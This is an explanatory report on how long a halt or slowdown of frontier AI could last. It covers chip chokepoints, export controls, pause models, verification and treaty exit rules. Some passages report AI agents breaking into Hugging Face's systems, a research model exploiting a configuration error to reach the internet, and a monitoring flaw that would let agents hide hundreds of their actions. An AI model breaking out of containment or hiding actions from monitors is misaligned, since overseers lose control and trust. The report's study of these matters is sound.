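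Two South Korean companies make most of the memory that feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. The American company Micron makes most of the rest, so South Korea's control is weaker than Taiwan's. TSMC and its rivals print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. These machines contain German optics and American parts, so the Netherlands can block their sale but couldn't build them alone. Japanese firms sell other essential machines, as well as about 55% of silicon wafers and 70% of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing, if the undated chart *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* is right.

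China comes closest to having the whole supply chain at home, but its output is low in quality and volume. It can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its factories print chips with older ones, which is slower and ruins more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 unless Huawei gets foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

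If Taiwan stopped exporting chips tomorrow, the millions already in data centres would keep working for years, and a country could combine the ones it has for a single large training run. Supply chokepoints are therefore effective at preventing a country from building up compute, but do little to stop one that already has it.

### Why a host country matters

A host country provides land, electricity and permits for data centres that foreign firms own or rent. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but its southern state of Johor has become one of the main places where Chinese companies rent advanced chips. Epoch tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that three Johor sites hold about 94% of it. Most of the rest is in a data centre that the American company Oracle runs on the Indonesian island of Batam.

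ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute that Chinese firms could use to train their most advanced models. The second figure is higher because rented chips are in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The rented chips total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

A government can inspect the data centres on its territory, demand the names of their customers or cut off their power, no matter who owns the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A host country that stayed outside an agreement could instead let a company from a restricting country continue its work there, much as a fertility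 clinic abroad can treat patients whose own country forbids the procedure. It could also take over the chips, but it would then need engineers, who might be easier to hire if other countries had just closed their laboratories.

### What export controls have and have not prevented

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because American companies design them and the factories depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world have required a licence since November 2023.

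Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. Trade data also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that relied on documents, identified only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

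Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad without smuggling them. The rules covered the shipment of a chip, and a Chinese company using a server in Johor received no shipment. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a certain amount of compute, about what 750 H100s provide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the owner starts using them for such customers. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

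The main doubt about the rule is enforcement. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, and the biggest Johor operator gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk expects Chinese frontier compute to fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops. American policy has also changed direction. In January 2026 the government began to consider licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, limiting shipments of each product to half the volume sold to American customers, according to the Federal Register.

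The controls have probably done a good deal to keep China's share of compute near a tenth, but Chinese firms also have smaller budgets and would have bought less than American ones even in a free market. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the large American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Chinese firms still clearly want more chips than they can get. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and the American government returned the applications without a decision.

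Controls have been much less successful at keeping Chinese models behind. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

### How the list grows

Suppose the leading laboratories stop, so that the best system in the world stays as it is today, and that training it took an amount of compute C. Suppose also that methods elsewhere keep improving, so that the compute needed to train an equally good system falls by a factor g each year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ. A country with one twentieth of the original amount can train the system once gᵗ = 20, which gives:

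t = ln 20 ÷ ln g

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Country with 1/20 of the compute | With 1/100 | With 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16x | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60x | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Because a country closes the gap by multiplying its compute, one that starts with a hundredth of the compute it needs waits only about one and a half times as long as one that starts with a twentieth, not five times as long.

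The lowest rate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The two highest come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given test score with less training compute than any earlier model, and described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. The 6x row is simply a value in between.

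Scher's rates include what followers learn from leaders' published methods and possibly from distillation, so they are the most likely to fall in a slowdown. The Institute for Progress's figures suggest a lower rate. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead without distillation, the leaders' bigger training runs and better methods must together be equivalent to about 13 times more compute each year. Epoch has estimated that the compute used in the largest runs grew by four to five times a year, which leaves roughly 3x a year for better methods.

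Even the 3x rate assumes that progress would continue at the same speed without the leading laboratories. That is a weak assumption, because those laboratories produced many of the improvements that Ho and colleagues measured, and testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, which the followers lack. If progress outside the restricting countries fell to 1.5x a year, a country with a twentieth of the compute would need more than seven years to make up the difference. But researchers who lost their jobs in the restricting countries might take unpublished methods abroad, which could speed the followers up for a while.

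A twentieth of the compute for one training run also takes far fewer chips than a twentieth of the world's supply. Suppose training at the frozen frontier took 500,000 H100-equivalents running for three months. A country would then need only 25,000 over the same period, or about one in every 700 in the world. Well over a dozen countries probably have that many within their borders already, though American companies own a large share of those chips. A frontier project also needs compute for experiments, often more than for the final run, so a country would actually need more than 25,000.

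The formula also assumes that a country's compute stays the same. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a country's own compute grew that fast while methods improved 3x a year, the two would multiply to 7.5x a year, and the wait would fall from 2.7 years to 1.5. The country could buy chips at that rate only if the United States, Taiwan and South Korea kept selling them.

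## How long would an AI slowdown by one or two countries hold?

No government has yet ordered its companies to stop frontier AI development, so nobody has measured how quickly rivals would catch up with a country that did. The evidence consists of a few short pauses by companies in 2026 and some mathematical models of what governments might do.

### What the companies' pauses showed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for times when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, so the promise no longer covers a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

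OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Its rivals didn't wait, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

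Anthropic also held back. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

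A six-week pause uses up a noticeable part of a developer's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and half of a three-month lead over an American rival. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing limits on how far AI could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but they didn't announce a pause of their own.

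These episodes are limited evidence of how long a slowdown would hold. OpenAI was repairing faults and restarted once it had fixed them, so its pauses don't show how long it would hold back while a rival overtook it. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It also cites better evidence of what a company loses through restraint. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

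Unlike these companies, a government can stop every developer under its law at once. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?*, each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others, and the same is true among countries. A national pause would end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not their race with DeepSeek.

### How long one country could stop

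Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts the model at a future date when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research. The follower progresses in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × the gap

The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader's work. Each month it closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap between them.

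An invented example shows why this gives a leader more time than one might expect. Suppose the follower is 60 units behind and gains 2 units a month from its own research and 8 from diffusion. If the leader also gains 10 a month, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because diffusion shrinks with the gap. After six months, the follower is still 19 units behind and learns only about 2.5 units a month from the leader.

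Gan's formula for a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research when the leader stops. In the example, u is 4 and δ is 8/60, which gives 12 months.

Gan's follower is much like this one. It is six months behind, takes 12 months to catch a halted leader, and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan calculated the 81% from the other two figures rather than measuring it, and those two figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the real follower depends less on the leader than that, it will catch up sooner.

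In this model, the leading country can stop for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it halved diffusion, for example by guarding its research better, it could stop for about 15 months.

How much safer the pause would make the world depends on whether the follower keeps going after the leader finishes. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe, which rises to 80% with both countries racing. A 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, lowers this to 29%, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower keeps going until it finishes too, the pause only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 94%.

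Slowing down can also be worse than stopping. Gan tests a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule makes the leader's work safer but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. It takes effect late, when the systems are most capable, and the follower then catches up in capability with weaker safety research.

### Why a two-country pause weakens with time

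If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, and the danger is that one of them secretly advances. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, because data centres have other uses. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year.

In the invented example, a follower that breaks the agreement after one year gains 4 units a month from its own research instead of 2, and catches up in about 8 months. If it breaks the agreement after two years, it gains 8 units a month and catches up in about 5 months. The leader is still 60 units ahead, but it has less than half as much time to notice and respond as it had at the start.

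Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, it restarts its own work and both get 1.0. If the probability of being caught in time is p, cheating has an expected value of 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than complying once p reaches 32%.

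The inspectors therefore need a 32% chance of discovering a breakout before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time falls, they have to search harder for the same chance, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from a pause.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
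|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

*From the figures in Gan's example.*

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the two countries would no longer agree to pay for it. If they halve the cost, the pause can last through month 31.8, by which time the follower couldn't catch up before the planned end at month 36. If the cost doubles, they can't afford enough monitoring even on the first day. The pause lasts until month 25.5 if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify it, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the pause lasts only until month 10.9.

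Catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would address the cause. In Gan's model, catch-up time wouldn't shrink at all if research capacity stayed constant. But better methods have the same effect as more chips, as the earlier calculation of efficiency gains showed, so the agreement would have to limit research as well.

### How far to trust the dates

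Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Changing these values can move the dates a great deal. The baseline gives each country an equal share of control if they race. If the leader would get 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the pause can be sustained only until month 2.9.

Gan's payoffs also assume lower risks of catastrophe than the rest of his model produces. When he uses the model's own risks instead, racing becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the other side cheating. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. With these risks, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

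China probably has more compute than Gan's follower, whose own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has a 16-fold advantage in training compute, which would put China at about 6%. In the closest case in Gan's results, a follower with about 7%, still six months behind, catches up in 9.1 months, and the pause could hold until month 8. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

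A 32% chance of discovery also means that cheating would succeed about two times in three. The governments in Gan's model accept this because they care only about whether cheating is worthwhile on average. A government that wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would need monitoring that costs 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

Gan may, however, overstate the temptation to cheat, because he treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In his own simulation, the follower slows down once it has nobody to learn from, so a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower advanced would still reach the final stage first. A government that expected this would have less reason to cheat.

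Even the most favourable dates are well short of what some slowdown advocates want. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040. Lifland (2026) writes for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

### When neither country would want to cheat

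Gan assumes that each country would cheat if nobody were watching. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a country would keep to a pause without monitoring. It models a leader and a laggard that each choose once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything).

Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both countries C. When the rival pauses, a country should pause too if:

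C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the chance that the rival would win if both behaved alike, and σ measures technological uncertainty. For evenly matched countries, q is one half. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. This threshold falls to 0.8 if the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, because losing the race matters less, and to about 0.8 if σ doubles, because racing achieves less. Racing against an equal that has paused raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when uncertainty is low, but only to 68% when it is higher.

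Countries may not pause even when a pause would be stable. For the evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing is also stable until catastrophe is about nine times as bad as winning is good. When both pausing and racing are stable, each country should pause only if it trusts the other to do so, much as each country in Nordhaus's climate club should join only if it expects others to.

A large lead makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause, because it would almost certainly lose if it didn't race. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both behaved alike, the laggard should race against a paused leader unless catastrophe is almost four times as bad as winning is good. In Gan's model, however, a wider lead helps an agreement because it gives the leader more time to respond. Both effects are plausible, so a large American lead might make a pause easier to police but harder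 for China to accept.

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one of the two countries always wins. Accounting for a serious chance that nobody can build superintelligence would require a different model.

They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. They rely mostly on American polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

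Both models include only two countries, so neither allows for a third that advances while the others wait. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a stable pause less likely.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verifying many AI agreements is probably feasible, though most of the methods need years of development. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. New chips are easier to track from the factory because few companies make them.

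Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are used for. A data centre could keep a register of its computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the register is accurate. They would need a secure data centre that both countries trusted. Another method is to divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with slow connections between the groups. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

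Research is harder to monitor than training. Researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It could hardly use the large monitored data centres, because inspectors reviewing the code there might notice an unfamiliar method.

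Of the 28 methods Scher lists, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at finding secret projects. He guesses that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could plausibly keep track of them. Monitoring people would help less if AI systems took over the research, since a secret project would then need chips but hardly any people who might talk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

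It is unclear whether these methods would give the 32% yearly chance of discovery that Gan's example requires at the start, or the 48% it requires by month 18. The chance seems to have been roughly 6% a year for the Soviet biological weapons programme. A secret AI project would probably be easier to find, because it would need many advanced chips. Detection also depends on governments using the powers they have. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has.

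For declared laboratories, Scher favours automated checks in which an AI system reads the code and reports only possible violations. These checks could fail too. In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't confirmed this.

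Inspections also create security risks, which Gan's monitoring cost leaves out because it includes only resources. He cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Iran makes a similar complaint about nuclear inspectors. Inspectors checking AI development might learn where a rival's most important data centres are, or how it trains its models. Engineers are designing tools that would confirm compliance without revealing anything else, but most of these tools aren't ready.

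Such leaks would also shorten the pause, because anything the follower learns from inspections adds to diffusion. In the invented example, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, the same reduction as a year of growth in compute.

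## How many jurisdictions would a lasting AI slowdown need?

The models of a two-country pause leave out any third country that buys chips while the other two pause. The number of governments an agreement needs also depends on how much they want to slow down. This can range from a full halt, in which nobody trains a system more capable than today's best, to a mild slowdown, in which developers continue more slowly, for example because a regulator has to approve each large training run.

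One country can manage a mild slowdown alone for a while by using up its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and China progresses at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If American developers stop, China draws level after six months. At half speed it draws level after 12 months, and at three-quarters speed after 24. In each case, though, the best system in the world ends up six months behind where it would have been. A country acting alone can spread the delay over a longer time, but the delay can't exceed its lead. (If the follower learns from the leader, the delay can be somewhat larger.)

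### Who the proposals would bring in

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that developers first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate their pace with one another, with worldwide government cooperation to follow. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies can do this without waiting for a treaty, but evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, and company measures don't bind DeepSeek. Competitors who agree to limit their output may also break competition law, so coordinating their pace probably requires government approval.

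The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts with two governments, the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. It would slow AI rather than freeze it, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggests that the economy could still double in size every year.

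Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* identifies the plan's biggest assumption as cooperation between the United States and China, which deeply distrust each other, since each would have to accept invasive monitoring of its most strategic infrastructure. A commenter in the discussion thread *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that limits on giant data centres aren't enough and proposes also restricting who may learn about AI research. Plan A would instead make the ideas public. This would make it easier for the two countries to check each other, but it would also give their methods to every country outside the deal.

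The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, wants a halt that covers every country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states and suppress dangerous projects in the rest, so the halt could cover every country without all of them signing.

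In a reply to critics, MIRI explains the incentives to join the treaty. Members could use the coalition's chips for permitted work, and the richer ones would pay most of the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would get no advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or staff banned research in any country. MIRI fears that even a few emigrating researchers could help an outsider disproportionately.

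The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored building.

The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, one chip will be able to do in about two and a half years what takes 16 chips today. Without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

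As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project, whether or not the host country had signed. This might work against a small country, but bombing a data centre in Russia would risk nuclear war. Strikes can also leave inspectors unable to see what a country is doing, as they did in Iran.

Another weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each block surprise inspections of their own sites. Such inspections need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, and these two countries are its only initial members. The draft gives both governments all the monitoring data and lets them run their own checks, but the other countries in the agreement would not have these protections.

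Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University would start with American allies and leave agreements with adversaries until last. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes that only countries whose AI rules meet an international agency's standards may import advanced chips. He points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

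Access to chips is a weaker incentive for a country that is learning to make its own. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy, because China is building its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thinks this industry is probably many years behind. Belfield's plan also includes a joint allied project to build frontier systems, so it would do more to control who develops AI than how fast they develop it.

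Some proposals start with middle powers, which build no leading systems. The most useful would be Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, because they could stop selling chips and the machines to make them. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a year of frontier progress is normally equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in compute, with better methods contributing a factor of about three. If training runs stopped growing, a year's worth of progress would take about two years and four months. That would be a considerable slowdown without American or Chinese consent. But the United States and China would keep millions of chips, and Taiwan depends on the United States for protection against China, so its government is unlikely to try this.

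### Could any such agreement happen, and should it?

Guerreschi, who runs a coalition of campaign groups, wants to persuade about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to co-lead a US-China treaty. His model is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to accept inspections and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. It tested its own bomb in 1949. China might see an AI freeze in much the same way, because it would preserve the American lead.

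Other critics think a slowdown would be a mistake even if governments could agree on one. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress dismissed Plan A because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks today's methods can't produce superintelligence would see a halt as a large sacrifice that prevents nothing.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create monitoring powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably refuse to join, and it would be disagreeing about the risk rather than free-riding.

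### Five possible coalitions

The table estimates how long a full halt starting at the end of 2026 might last before somebody builds a system better than today's best. The estimates assume that members keep wanting the halt, which is probably the least safe assumption.

| Who halts | Main ways for work to continue | How long it might hold | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Chinese developers, emigrating researchers | 6 to 12 months | China's ban on Bitcoin mining |
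| United States and supplier states | Chips that China owns, makes or smuggles | 1 to 2 years | Nuclear export controls after 1974 |
| United States and China | Third countries that buy chips, secret projects | 1.5 to 3 years | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Those two, suppliers and main data-centre hosts | Secret projects, scattered chips, small-scale research | 4 to 11 years | Montreal Protocol in its early years |
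| Nearly all states | Secret projects, members that leave | Possibly decades | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would cause a delay of about six months, and Gan's model puts it at about 12. If the supplier states joined, Chinese developers would keep the chips they already own but could lose access to new ones and to most of those they rent abroad. If they lost all their rented compute, ChinaTalk's estimate implies a further delay of about ten months by the end of 2028, for a total of one to two years.

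If China joins but the suppliers keep selling, a third country can buy what it needs to reach the frontier. Scher and colleagues guess that this would take a couple of years. The earlier efficiency calculation gives 1.5 to 2.7 years for a country that starts with a twentieth of the compute. Gan's baseline limit for a two-country pause is similar, at about 19 months, but it comes from the rising cost of catching cheats. American law already restricts many of the suppliers' sales, so a deal between the United States and China could automatically include some of the suppliers' controls.

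If the suppliers and hosts joined, outsiders could get few new chips. Outsiders with a hundredth of the computing power a frontier training run needs would reach today's frontier in about four years if training methods became three times as efficient each year, and in about 11 if a research ban cut that yearly gain to 1.5 times. This also assumes that the United States and China trust the monitoring. Adding members wouldn't create that trust. But if the suppliers held back new chips, a cheater would take longer to catch up, which would give inspectors more time to notice.

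The last row is not based on a calculation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived for decades with nuclear-armed states outside it, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one superintelligence built outside their treaty would be comparable to a nuclear war. A halt that worked only as well as the NPT would therefore fail by their standard.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and lasted until the United States left in 2002. This is encouraging for an AI agreement between two rivals, but missile defences were easier to control than AI because radars and launch sites take years to build and are visible to satellites.

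A mild slowdown can last much longer than a halt with the same members. At half speed, a year of frontier progress would be equivalent to using about 3.6 times more compute (the square root of 13, the full-speed figure). A country that can't get new chips can progress only through better methods, which are equivalent to about three times more compute each year, so it would slowly fall further behind. On these figures, the United States and the supplier states could progress at half speed for years without China overtaking them. In practice the difference in pace would be smaller, and might disappear, because China makes some chips, learns from American models and could move more of its existing compute into training.

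A halt meant to last more than a few years would probably need between 15 and 25 jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. They would include the United States, China, the countries that supply chips, countries with smaller developers such as Britain and Canada, and data-center hosts such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. This estimate relies on the earlier guess that a country needs about 25,000 H100-equivalents to catch up with a frozen frontier. The number of jurisdictions would grow as chips spread and methods improved.

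Taiwan would be the hardest jurisdiction to include, because China claims it as a province and would object to its signing as a state. But Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's rules without joining, and it could do the same with an AI agreement.

### How members could leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly have rules for members that want to leave before then. A treaty without an exit clause is harder to leave because international law generally forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it. But a state can still plead a fundamental, unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely example would be an outsider gaining a real chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

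The proposals differ mainly over how much notice a member should give before leaving. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, during which the departing member would remove its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Other members could still attack its AI projects after it left. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time. If an outsider started building one, members could leave soon enough to stay ahead of it.

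A long notice period for withdrawal protects members from one another, but it also keeps them bound if an outsider races ahead. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign while some capable countries stay out. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. An agreement that includes more of the capable countries can therefore have stricter exit terms.

The rule about removing chips probably would not bind the largest members. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and no other government could force it to ship those chips abroad. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Either measure would give members much more to lose by leaving, but a government might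 well refuse to let a rival switch off its data centres.

Finke would also have the agreement expire after five years, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely speed up. Members could extend it by two years if they couldn't agree. An expiry date makes signing easier, but developers would use the time to prepare. If chip sales kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would be almost 100 times as large after five years, so a race that restarted then could move much faster than before.

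Plan A's supporters use a similar argument against a full halt. According to the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, they reason that treaties don't last forever (the START nuclear agreements fell apart after about thirty years), so it is better to build superintelligence under good conditions than to restart the race in chaos. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can be confident of making superintelligence safe on a short schedule. They admit that a cheat could move quickly if AI chips still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a cheat might need a decade or more.

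Countries can also leave when their governments change. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined, and left again in January 2026. A president can join such an agreement without a Senate vote, and the next president can leave it just as easily. A formal treaty is harder to undo politically, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

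No government has committed to slowing frontier AI, but the United States and China talk about its dangers more than they used to. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, which China calls simply an AI dialogue.

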